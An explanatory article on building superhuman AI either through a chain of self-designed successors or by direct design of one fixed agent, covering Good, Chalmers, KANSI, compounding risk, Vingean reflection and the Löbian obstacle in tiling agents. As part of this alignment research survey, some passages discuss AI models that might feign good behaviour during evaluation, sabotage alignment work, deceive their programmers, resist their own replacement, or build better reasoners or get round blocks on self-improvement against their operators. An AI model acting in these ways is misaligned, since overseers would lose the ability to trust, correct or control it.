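# Building powerful AI through a chain of successors or designing one powerful agent directly

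## The two routes and the problem of trusting a successor

An artificial intelligence far more capable than any person could come about in two ways. In direct design, people build the powerful agent themselves, without weaker AI agents designing intermediate ones. In a chain, people build a weaker agent that designs a somewhat stronger one, and so on until one reaches the level the first designers were aiming for. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent's successor is any agent it designs, trains or approves, including a modified version of itself, and each move from an agent to its successor is a step.

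The two routes differ in who does the designing, and a machine that learns can belong to either. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) begins its history of the subject with Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it into an adult one. Turing's machine is a case of direct design if human teachers run the whole education, but it becomes a chain once the half-educated machine starts rewriting itself or designing a better pupil.

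Researchers call an agent aligned when it pursues what its designers intend, including on tasks they cannot check. Direct design requires people to align an agent far more capable than themselves. In a chain, people need to align only a modestly capable first agent, but the alignment of every later agent depends on design work that earlier agents did and that people may be unable to follow.

### The premise behind the chain

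The usual reason for building a chain is that the designers cannot reach the target in one move. An agent, on this premise, can design something somewhat more capable than itself but cannot jump to an agent of any capability it likes. Write c for an agent's capability and r(c) for its design reach, meaning the capability of the best successor it can produce. Let C be the target, and let c₀ be the capability of whoever starts the process, people included. A chain is necessary when

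c₀ < r(c₀) < C.

The starting agent builds a successor of capability c₁, which is at most r(c₀). That successor builds one of capability c₂, which is at most r(c₁), and so on until some cₙ is at least C. If r(c₀) is at least C, direct design is possible and the chain is optional.

A project might still want a chain for safety, even though its staff could build the target directly. An agent might be able to build a very capable successor but not an aligned one of the same capability, in which case its reach for aligned successors is shorter than r(c).

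Nothing guarantees that r(c) exceeds c. J. S. Hall points out that if people can eventually create an artificial intellect equal to their own, that intellect can create another of the same level, but it does not follow that either can create a better one. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought that below a critical level of complexity, machines that build machines would produce ever poorer ones (r(c) < c), while above it each could produce something more complex than itself (r(c) > c).

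### From Good's machine to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of the chain in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good mentioned this condition only briefly, but most of the later literature on safety is about it. His scheme combines the two routes, because people first build a machine more intelligent than themselves and that machine then starts the chain.

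Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, proposed starting the chain with a less capable system, a "seed AI", which he defined as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-improvement is recursive when each improvement also makes the system better at improving itself. Human culture grew fast without this, because an already powerful but roughly constant human brain kept adding to a stock of knowledge.

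Yudkowsky did not think this made the first part of the work easy. A weak AI understands little, including about itself, so at first it could improve only small parts of its own design, and only where programmers had supplied a simple measure of success. The programmers would do nearly all the improving for a long time. An early improvement by the AI might lead to a second but no further, because the AI would be responsible for too few of its own components for the effect to spread. He concluded that an AI begins to improve itself in this way only after its programmers have made it fairly intelligent, so the process is not a shortcut to building the first AI. Even on this account, a chain of successors begins with a large amount of direct design, and the dispute is about how much is needed.

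### The chain as an induction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put Good's reasoning into the form of a mathematical induction, which proves a claim for a starting case and then shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. He calls the first system above the human level AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, and if enough gains of δ add up to superintelligence, then superintelligence follows unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The argument works even if intelligence is not a single quantity, because it applies to any capacity for which an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate.

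The key assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each agent can build a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, a chain multiplies capability a hundredfold in 49 steps. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit or correlate poorly with design skill, or returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain is followed by gains of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. In that last case, every agent still builds something better than itself, but the chain never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it began. The premise that r(c) exceeds c therefore doesn't guarantee that a chain reaches its target, because the gains could shrink too fast.

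Yampolskiy gives an example from ordinary software in which the gains do shrink. A program that optimises other programs for speed can process its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds the gain falls to zero. The example is a reason for caution, but such an optimiser only makes the same algorithm run faster, whereas the chain Good and Chalmers imagined would invent new algorithms. In 2015, Yampolskiy considered it the fundamental open problem of the field whether a system can deliberately invent another system more capable than itself.

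The philosopher David Thorstad uses historical evidence to dispute the proportionality thesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On problems such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware has produced only linear gains in performance. These figures measure the effect of more hardware rather than of a better designer, but they do suggest that later steps may require far more resources than early ones.

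Chalmers's premises don't concern goals, so a chain could satisfy all of them and still produce a superintelligent agent that nobody wanted. To avoid claiming that proportionality holds for every possible system, he restricts the induction to systems with some property φ. People must be able to produce a first system with φ, and each system with φ must be able to produce a better one that also has it. If φ is alignment, this restriction gives two conditions for a safe chain. The first agent must be aligned (the base case), and each agent must be able to create its successor and align it (the inductive step).

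One alignment researcher, who stated the two conditions this way when OpenAI's GPT-5 was current, thought the base case was much easier. The argument assumes that an agent able to start the chain is close at hand and will resemble existing language models, only slightly smarter, though the researcher considers this probably false. If the assumption holds, researchers already have systems that closely resemble the base case and can learn from experiments on them, which they cannot do with an agent that does not exist. Existing models sometimes lie or flatter, and companies have not fully fixed these faults despite strong commercial reasons to do so, but the faults look easier to fix than a superintelligence would be to align. The researcher also thought it very unlikely that GPT-5 was feigning good behaviour in order to sabotage the alignment research people gave it. After the base case, people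 no longer align the agents themselves, so success depends on how good each agent is at aligning the next.

Critics replied that current models may behave well because they lack opportunities to misbehave. A model with little memory and few options mostly does what users ask, but it might behave differently with lasting memory, more freedom and time to reason about its own goals. Newer models also often recognise when someone is evaluating them, which makes a clean record weaker evidence. The argument's author answered that the base case would fail in this way only if models became dangerous at about the same level of capability at which they became able to start a chain, and saw no strong reason to expect the two to coincide. This reply is reasonable for a model only slightly stronger than one already in use, but it weakens as the gap in capability grows between the model that people tested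 and the one that starts the chain. It also does not support the inductive step.

### Judging an agent without predicting it

The inductive step requires an agent to approve a successor more capable than itself without predicting exactly what the successor will do. If the agent could predict every action in advance, it could take those actions itself and would have little use for the successor. It therefore needs a way to reason reliably about agents like itself, or smarter, whose exact actions it cannot predict. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

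People have solved the problem in narrow cases. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves or Kasparov's replies, but they could examine how it searched the tree of possible moves and countermoves. This gave them good reason to believe, in the abstract, that it was looking for wins and doing so effectively. If they had instead judged each move themselves, they would have had to reject any move too deep for them to understand, and the program would have played no better than they did.

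The same reasoning applies to an agent's view of its own future. A chess program that can decide whether to search for another minute cannot predict what it will find, because if it could, it would not need to search. It should continue only if it has reason to expect that the extra search will help it win. Mathematicians have tried to turn reasons of this kind into formal proofs, in work called tiling agents.

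An agent, human or AI, that has a belief about how a successor reasons must still decide whether to let the successor act on its own judgement. The trust problem is the question of when doing so is justified. It is an old problem, faced by monarchs who name an heir and by founders who want an organisation to keep to its purpose after they have gone. Those successors are usually about as able as the person choosing them, but in a chain each successor is designed to be more able than the agent choosing it. That agent may also be unable to state its own goals precisely enough to check that the successor shares them.

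A chess program is easier to trust than a general agent. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that chess programmers had an exact definition of checkmate and could describe perfect play as a search through a tree of positions. No computer can complete that search, but the description explains why a practical shortcut should work. Nobody has a comparable definition of what people want from a general agent, and testing does not make up for the lack of one. The agenda describes an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that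 seemed relevant would not have produced this solution.

Soares and Fallenstein do allow for a chain in which early smarter-than-human systems take over part of the task of designing safer ones, if people can trust the research those systems produce. A capable automated engineer could do sound work on computer vision, they argue, because better vision helps with almost any goal the engineer might have. But an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers should not be trusted to design agents that tolerate correction. On this view, people have to finish part of the theory before the chain begins, so the base case involves a good deal more than aligning a well-behaved model.

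### Compounding risk

Even a chain of careful steps can be risky, because the chance of failure accumulates. If each step produces an aligned successor with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent a step, a ten-step chain succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred-step chain succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. The 49-step chain that multiplied capability a hundredfold would succeed 61 per cent of the time at 99 per cent a step, and 8 per cent of the time at 95 per cent a step. For a hundred-step chain to fail no more than one time in ten, each step could fail no more than about once in 950 attempts.

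These figures alone do not show that direct design is better. It avoids accumulating risk over many steps, but its single step may be less likely to succeed because it is so large. If people had a 50 per cent chance of aligning the target directly, ten steps at 95 per cent each would be a better bet, but twenty would be a worse one, with a 36 per cent chance of success. The comparison depends on how quickly the risk of a step falls as the step gets smaller, which cannot be worked out by multiplying the probabilities.

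The formula pⁿ also assumes that failures are independent, so that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But agents in a chain may use similar methods and share blind spots. In the extreme case, where a method either works at every step or fails at the first, a chain of a hundred steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Dependence can also lower the chain's chance of success, because a subtle fault in one agent may make it worse at aligning its successor. And p may fall as the agents grow harder to understand.

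The other assumption is that nothing repairs a failure, so one misaligned agent makes all its successors misaligned too. If some check caught half of the failures, and the designers could discard the bad successor and try again, the hundred-step chain would succeed about 60 per cent of the time instead of 37. This requires that the check keep working on agents more capable than whoever runs it, and that the failed successor not prevent its own replacement.

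## Direct design: one agent that does not improve itself

A project that builds one powerful AI agent directly avoids the risk that accumulates along a chain of successors. Arbital's entry *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI), which reflects Yudkowsky's thinking, describes such a design. People build the first decisively powerful AI out of algorithms they understand, and the AI does not extensively modify itself. Its power might come from scale. In the entry's example, well-structured algorithms similar to deep learning run on a computing cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's, and the resulting agent can work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology. The builders continuously monitor the agent's processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

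Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* lists KANSI alongside oracles, which only answer questions, and task-directed agents, which pursue limited goals set by a user. One agent could be both a KANSI and an oracle, because KANSI describes how an agent works and came about, while the other two categories describe what it is for.

### What stays fixed and what the agent can learn

The known algorithm is the procedure the agent uses to learn, search and plan. The agent's knowledge can still change. A KANSI could learn chemistry from data and form plans its builders never thought of, as long as it used the procedure they gave it.

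Direct design takes far less work if the agent can learn. Turing estimated that sixty programmers working for fifty years might write an adult mind by hand. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) compares this with the work of educating a child machine, which would take part of one adult's time for twenty years, or less than 1 per cent of Turing's 3,000 person-years. Half a century of research had not produced the learning ability that Turing hoped would be simple to program, and Hall admits that nobody knew how much code it would need.

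Unlike a seed AI, a KANSI would not rewrite its own search procedure if it discovered a better way to search.

### The case for a fixed design

A KANSI builds no successor, so nobody has to explain how it could tell a safe successor from a dangerous one. According to Arbital, several other problems should also become much simpler. One is ensuring reflective stability, which means that an agent keeps a property when it has the chance to change itself. Another is ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about within the agent's representation of the world. People would have to solve this problem again each time the agent redesigned its representations. Limits on dangerous capabilities would also be easier to maintain in a design that stays the same.

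A safety argument for a KANSI has to cover only one design. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies to particular source code, so a self-improving system would need a new proof after every rewrite. He suspects that proving a slightly modified program safe may be easier than proving an entirely new one safe, which would reduce the work for a chain of successors but not eliminate it. He also worries that errors that are harmless at first and hard to detect could build on one another over generations until the system misjudges its own successors or breaks down. A fixed design can also contain hidden errors, but they would not accumulate through redesigns.

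One alignment researcher who works on KANSI designs has proposed a looser version. The learning algorithm's "meta level", which governs how the system learns, is fixed, but the resulting AI can become very powerful at the "object level", which is whatever the system learns to do. The researcher wanted alignment good enough for one decisive task rather than for unlimited self-improvement, and thought a fixed meta level might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI would end up with desirable properties. Theorists could then avoid some of the difficulty of the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true.

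A researcher who studies tiling agents replied that he had already lost interest in approaches based on that obstacle, because results about probabilities looked strong enough and had more natural solutions. He did not rule out a project built around one decisive task, but he was more hopeful about safety criteria that many researchers could agree on and that might reach commercial AI, perhaps through regulation. His reply removes one motive for a fixed meta level but leaves the other, since a guarantee has less to cover if the system's learning rule never changes.

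A commenter on Arbital's entry doubted that the distinction matters at all. The commenter argued that if people can align one year's AI systems, using those systems to help design the next year's does not make alignment significantly harder. A defender of KANSI replied that AI systems may become good at designing AI well before they can help with alignment, and cited Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that achieved some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat. The commenter conceded that alignment may progress more slowly, because researchers can test AI designs by experiment but may be able to check alignment work only by asking people. The commenter was still not convinced that AI would be no help with alignment. The dispute is therefore about whether alignment can be carried from one generation of systems to the next, and KANSI appeals mainly to those who expect that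 it cannot.

### Whether people can build it first

People can build a KANSI of the target capability C only if their own design reach, r(c₀), is at least C. Extra computing power raises r(c₀), because people can run a design they already understand at a larger scale, but the increase may not be enough to reach C.

Arbital does not assume that it will. A project that restricts itself to KANSI gives up whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how large that gain is or at what stage it would appear. If it is small or comes late, a well-funded organisation with a lead in algorithms could build a KANSI before a smaller competitor built something more dangerous. If it is large and comes early, competitors will overtake the cautious organisation unless they also hold back. This uncertainty is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky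 works, did not confine its research to KANSI designs.

The commenter placed KANSI among proposals in which people build inefficient AI and then coordinate so that nobody is under pressure to use a more efficient kind. The commenter thought people would coordinate this way only if the world became convinced that the danger was extreme. The objection is strong if self-improvement brings large gains, but weak if a fixed design at sufficient scale is competitive without it.

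People already design AI with the help of software, including AI. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want to extend this collaboration. They consider self-improvement "fraught with danger" and likely to take time, so they propose building systems specifically to be good at doing AI research with human researchers, from choosing ideas to running experiments. This approach falls between the two routes. It increases what people can design and keeps them involved in the research, but as the AI contributes more of the design, the project comes to resemble a chain of successors.

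### The bootstrap fallacy and the limits of self-improvement

If self-improvement does not work, an agent loses nothing by having a fixed design. Some AI researchers have called the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of attempts had failed. According to Hall, systems that learned from experience could not learn outside an area defined in advance, while general systems "learned" only when people programmed them. Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but both stalled. Hall also argues that chimpanzees learn a great deal but would never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and that people might face a similar limit at a higher level of intelligence.

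Hall nevertheless concludes that the ceiling is not universal. Evolution also searches for new structures and builds on what it finds, yet it did not stop at single-celled life, as the same reasoning would predict. His main example is the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, age and become set in their thinking, but scientists as a community have repeatedly replaced their basic assumptions, and there is no obvious limit to what they can learn together. A machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form such a community. Hall therefore expects unlimited self-improvement to require many AIs at the level of research scientists, and to begin more slowly than one would expect from a single self-rewriting program.

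Yampolskiy collects more formal arguments against self-improvement, including a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a program R cannot solve a problem X, and that R then rewrites itself into a program that can. Because R did the rewriting, it counts as part of R's way of solving X, so R could solve X after all. Whether this argument works depends on what "cannot solve" means. If it means that R has no way to reach a solution, even by building something else, the conclusion follows trivially. If it means only that R's present code does not solve X, there is no contradiction, just as a person who cannot multiply two long numbers mentally can still build a calculator that does.

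Another argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether every possible program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as high intelligence. This hinders a system that searches blindly through all programs for a better version of itself. Yampolskiy notes that the theorem does not apply in the same way to programs that a designer has built for a purpose. A designer still has difficulty deciding what counts as better, for example when one version plays better chess and another plays better poker.

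The mathematician's measure of a program's complexity is the length of the shortest description that produces it. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that repeated self-improvement can raise this quantity only very slowly. To specify the nth version, one needs the first program and the number n, because running the first program through n rewrites produces the rest. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so

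K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log n),

where K is the complexity and Pₙ the nth version. A million rewrites can add only about 20 bits beyond a constant. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system would gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound is a weaker objection to self-improvement than it looks. It applies only to a closed system, which receives no new data, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads or runs experiments. Complexity also differs from capability, since a short program that took a great deal of computation to find can be extremely useful. And the bound applies equally to a KANSI that runs for n steps without outside information, so it gives no reason to prefer a fixed design.

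Two of the obstacles to self-improvement that Yampolskiy lists would favour a fixed design more directly. Any system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. A system that fully understands itself at first might also lose that ability as it grows. But Yampolskiy presents these as possibilities rather than theorems, and he thinks the ultimate limits are probably so far away that a system could look superintelligent to people before reaching them. The historical record has also changed since he and Hall wrote. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, covers agents that improve themselves in an open-ended search and others that conduct AI research autonomously. A fixed design probably gives up some capability, but how much is unknown.

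### One large change of conditions

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations people train or test an agent in and those it later acts in. In *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, Yudkowsky (2016) names large gains in capability between training and use as one of the main reasons to expect alignment to be hard. He concludes that the first very capable AIs should not improve themselves. But the same concern applies to direct design if people test a weak version and then switch on a far stronger one. Direct design may make in one step a change that a chain of successors can divide into smaller ones.

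Testing provides little protection against a shift of this size. If an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without a serious failure, its testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails seriously less than once in 1,000 trials of the same kind. This bound does not apply to a stronger agent with different options.

The builders of a KANSI could reduce the shift by running the same algorithm with slightly more computing power each time and examining it at each step. This would still be direct design, because no AI agent would have designed the next. The increases would be useful as long as people could judge what they saw. Beyond that level, the builders would have no slightly stronger aligned agent to examine the next version and find mistakes that people miss. A design error that appears only at high capability could then go uncorrected in the one agent the whole project depends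 on.

Under KANSI, people are meant to understand the algorithm and monitor what the agent is thinking. If they can recognise a bad plan before the agent acts on it, they do not have to rely on its behaviour in earlier tests. The safety of the large shift therefore depends on how well they can read the agent's reasoning at full power.

### Later selves, tools and helpers

An agent with a fixed algorithm still has to reason about later reasoners, starting with its future self. If it plans a project that takes years, it has to trust that future self, which will know more than it does now. The chess program faces a similar problem when it decides whether to search for another minute. From the agent's point of view, building a successor with the same goals is not deeply different from making sure its own goals stay the same.

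Arbital warns that a KANSI could leave its own code untouched and still build a better reasoner out of the materials around it, if there were a large difference between how it thinks and how it would like to think. People did something similar when they made calculators, because they wanted to do arithmetic differently but could not rewrite the functions of their brains. The builders' good intentions would not prevent a KANSI from doing this, and constant supervision might miss some cases. The entry therefore suggests that KANSI may need something like corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts and assists correction by its overseers. It also recommends research on reflective stability, to build an agent with little wish to think differently.

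Yudkowsky argues that a simple prohibition on self-improvement would be fragile. Greater capability helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to improve itself and, by default, would look for ways around a block. The builders would then depend on a safety measure that their agent was trying to defeat, so he wants to remove the incentive instead. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* makes the more general claim that when many strong goal-seeking processes are at work, no property or architecture lasts unless something makes it last. If this is right, designers who choose a fixed algorithm have to explain how it would stay fixed.

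Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the incentive is weaker than this reasoning assumes, because an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself that might not share its goals. People face the same trust problem with AI. The argument applies most strongly to an agent that has not worked out how to align a successor, and it gives an agent little reason to avoid calculators or other tools that don't threaten its goals.

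The commenter on Arbital raised a different doubt about guarding against self-modification. If an AI builds new AI systems against its operators' wishes, the operators have already failed to align it, and the new systems are a result of that failure rather than its cause. The commenter allowed an exception if capability can grow extremely fast, because a small failure inside an otherwise secure project could then produce a rival powerful enough to overwhelm the project. In that case, a KANSI that did not build such rivals would be safer, even if it was imperfectly aligned.

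Direct design thus narrows the reflection problem without removing it. A KANSI's future selves run an algorithm that people have studied, so one argument about that algorithm could cover them all if the argument holds no matter what the agent learns. If the agent builds a reasoner that works differently, the argument does not cover that reasoner.

### Where large trained models fall

Large neural networks are hard to assign to either route. People write the training program, which uses gradient descent to repeatedly adjust a network's numerical weights and reduce its errors. According to the defence of KANSI on Arbital, one could call this self-improvement, but with the systems of the time it did not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understood what was happening. On that view, a trained network could be a KANSI if its internal representations were transparent enough for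 people to monitor its thoughts.

People understand gradient descent much better than they understand what a large network has learned. The researcher who proposed the fixed meta level therefore put current deep learning in a third category, where the learned algorithm is unknown but the system does not fully redesign itself. This researcher hoped that convincing arguments about what such a system learns would also show that no part of it could start improving itself. The tiling researcher, who was more pessimistic, replied that people who do not know the learned algorithm cannot rule out that training has produced agents inside the network with their own views about self-improvement. He added that theorists could not rely on the result training would eventually converge to, because interesting systems would take too long to reach it.

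The structure of these models also makes the original kind of seed AI less likely. A seed AI was supposed to inspect and rewrite its own well-organised code, but a network's weights mix its procedures with its knowledge, and nobody has divided them into neat modules. A model could more easily improve the training program, write tools for itself or help train a new model. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* sorts self-improving systems by what they improve: their behaviour in use, the policy they acquire in training, the evaluator that defines what counts as better, or the research process itself. A model that acquires a better policy through a human-designed training procedure remains close to a KANSI. If it also chooses the evaluator or conducts the research that produces the next model, it is designing a successor, even if every model in the series learns by gradient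 descent.

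## Tiling agents: proving that a successor is safe

An AI agent that produces its own successor needs a standard for approving it, and the strictest standard available is mathematical proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that follow this standard. An agent is "tiling" if it approves successors that keep its goals and its standards for approving further successors, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

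In the simplest version of the model, an agent cannot approve an exact copy of itself. Much of the later work tries to remove this restriction without letting the agent approve too much.

### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent has a goal, G, and a formal theory, T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every proof. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action will achieve G, or at least change nothing that matters. Building a successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove in T that doing so is acceptable. The successor will apply the same rule to its own actions.

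Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked out a more detailed version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback, a default action such as doing nothing. It also has a "suggester", an intelligent component that looks for better actions but is not fully trusted by the designers. When the suggester proposes an action, it must supply a proof in T that the action's expected utility (its average value over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high as the fallback's. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it is not. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback, whatever the suggester proposes.

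The agent is also part of the world it reasons about. It treats its future self as another object in the environment and has to establish that this object will behave well. Leaving its own code alone is no different in principle from rewriting it, because both determine which agent will make the next decision.

Fallenstein and Soares thought the proof-based model was a reasonable place to start, even though real AI systems are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. Logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and a self-improving agent would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its next version. They also expected similar difficulties in agents that do not use proofs. The model also removes most ordinary reasons for distrust, because the goal is exact, the code runs as written, and the successor reasons from axioms that its parent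 already accepts. An agent that cannot justify trusting its successor under these conditions is unlikely to find it easier when they do not hold.

### Reasoning about a successor in general terms

A parent cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and argue that formal models of self-improvement should respect it. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser does not respect the principle. That model assumes the agent has already worked out the consequences of all its possible actions and can compare them, but the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor will do.

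In the proof-based model, as Arbital describes it, the Vingean principle lets the parent mention its successor's actions only inside a quantifier, a phrase such as "for every action". The parent can try to prove that for every action x, if the successor takes x, then x is acceptable. To do so, it may inspect the successor's design, for example to check that the motors never move until the verifier has accepted a proof. It is not allowed to simulate the successor to find out which x the successor will choose.

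### Löb's theorem

Suppose that T is consistent and strong enough to do arithmetic. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and T can represent such strings as numbers, so T can express statements about what T proves. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ", and T ⊢ φ for the fact that T does prove φ. In 1955 the mathematician M. H. Löb published the following theorem:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

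In words, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that T already proves. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, even though these implications only mean that the theory's proofs are reliable.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves a contradiction, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

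The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. A standard result of logic, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that T has a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose also that T proves □φ → φ. T can then derive each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), because anyone with a proof of L can turn it into a proof of □L → φ and combine that with a proof of □L.
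3. □L → □□L, because T can check a proof of L and so prove that one exists.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
6. L, because line 5 is the right-hand side of line 1.
7. □L, because T has now proved L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

This argument does not show that T is unreliable. Mathematicians have good reasons to think that the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, are true. Löb's theorem shows only that they cannot state those reasons in full as a proof inside Peano arithmetic. A version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so a real computer's finite resources do not by themselves remove the difficulty.

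### The obstacle with two agents

Suppose an agent A controls a dam and is considering whether to build a successor, B, which will take over tomorrow. Both use the theory T. B will see weather reports that A has not seen, and will then choose an action. By default, B will leave the gates as they are, but it could also lower the reservoir before a storm or blow up the dam. It will take one of these other actions only after finding a proof in T that the action is at least as good as leaving the gates alone.

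Write S(x) for "x is at least as good as holding". A wants to prove that whatever B does will satisfy S, and its argument would run as follows:

1. For every x, if B does x, then x is "hold" or □S(x). A can prove this by reading B's code.
2. S(hold), since holding is exactly as good as holding.
3. For every x, □S(x) → S(x). If T proves that an action is acceptable, then it is acceptable.
4. For every x, if B does x, then S(x). This follows from the first three lines.

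Line 4 would allow A to build B. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove line 3 only if it also proves S(x) for every x, including the action of blowing up the dam. Fallenstein and Soares reach the same conclusion for their general model, where T would have to prove that the fallback is the worst of all possible policies. If T proves only true statements about the dam, it cannot prove line 3. A therefore cannot infer that B will be right from the fact that B will have a proof, so it does not build B, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

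A refuses even if it has already proved in T that blowing up the dam is worse than holding. To conclude that B will not blow up the dam, A must also rule out that B will find a proof in T of the opposite. Such a proof would contradict A's, so A would have to prove that T contains no contradiction, which it cannot do, by Gödel's theorem.

A could avoid this problem for a particular weather report by running B's program on it. T can verify the result of any finite computation, so A could prove that B will lower the reservoir and then judge that action directly. But A would need to do this for every report B might receive, which means doing all of B's thinking in advance. The Löbian obstacle arises when A cannot work through its successor's decisions, and those are also the cases where a successor is most useful.

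The designers can approve A. They believe that T proves only true statements, so they conclude that an agent with this rule is at least as good as its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to justify a similar successor by the same argument, but the argument depends on the designers' belief about T, which T cannot prove.

*A simple model of the loebstacle* gives a much smaller example of the problem, in which each agent can continue, quit or explode. A sensible series of agents would continue indefinitely. Each agent looks through pairs of actions and utilities, starting with the highest utility, and takes the first action that Peano arithmetic proves will yield at least the paired utility. For some choices of the utilities that successive agents consider, this procedure fails to produce trust in the next agent.

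One slight relaxation of the standard would count an action as passable if it satisfies S or if T proves that it is passable. This repair fails, even though a series of approvals ought to end in an action that really is acceptable. The definition implies that if T proves an action passable, then the action is passable, so by Löb's theorem, T proves that every action is passable. B could then blow up the dam without any evidence that doing so was a good idea.

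### A chain with a limited number of steps

An agent can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ consists of T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. No theory has an axiom about its own reliability, so Löb's theorem causes no contradiction. Proving that all the theories are consistent takes an assumption somewhat stronger than ZFC, but mathematicians commonly make it to prove that ZFC itself is consistent.

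Suppose the designers of the dam's controller start at level 3:

- A₃ works in T₃. It wants to build A₂, which will act on proofs in T₂. T₃ has an axiom that T₂'s theorems are true, so A₃ can prove the line that A could not, and it builds A₂.
- A₂ works in T₂ and, by the same reasoning, approves A₁, which works in T₁.
- A₁ approves A₀, which works in T₀.
- A₀ can still lower the reservoir if it proves in T₀ that this is acceptable. But T₀ has no axiom about the reliability of any theory a successor might use, so this argument cannot justify another agent.

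A₃ never has to examine A₁ or A₀, because A₂ will build A₁ only after proving in T₂ that doing so is acceptable, and A₃ already accepts everything that T₂ proves. This chain has four agents and three approvals, and in general a chain that starts at level n can approve n steps. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself only seven times, which they did not consider satisfactory.

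Starting at a higher level postpones the end of the chain. The designers could start with a theory, T_ω, that has axioms about the reliability of every Tₙ. They would not have to fix the length of the chain in advance, because the first agent could give its successor any finite level. But it would have to choose a particular level, such as a million, and each later agent would need a lower one. Starting at a higher infinite level would not let the chain continue forever either, because every descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite, ends after finitely many steps.

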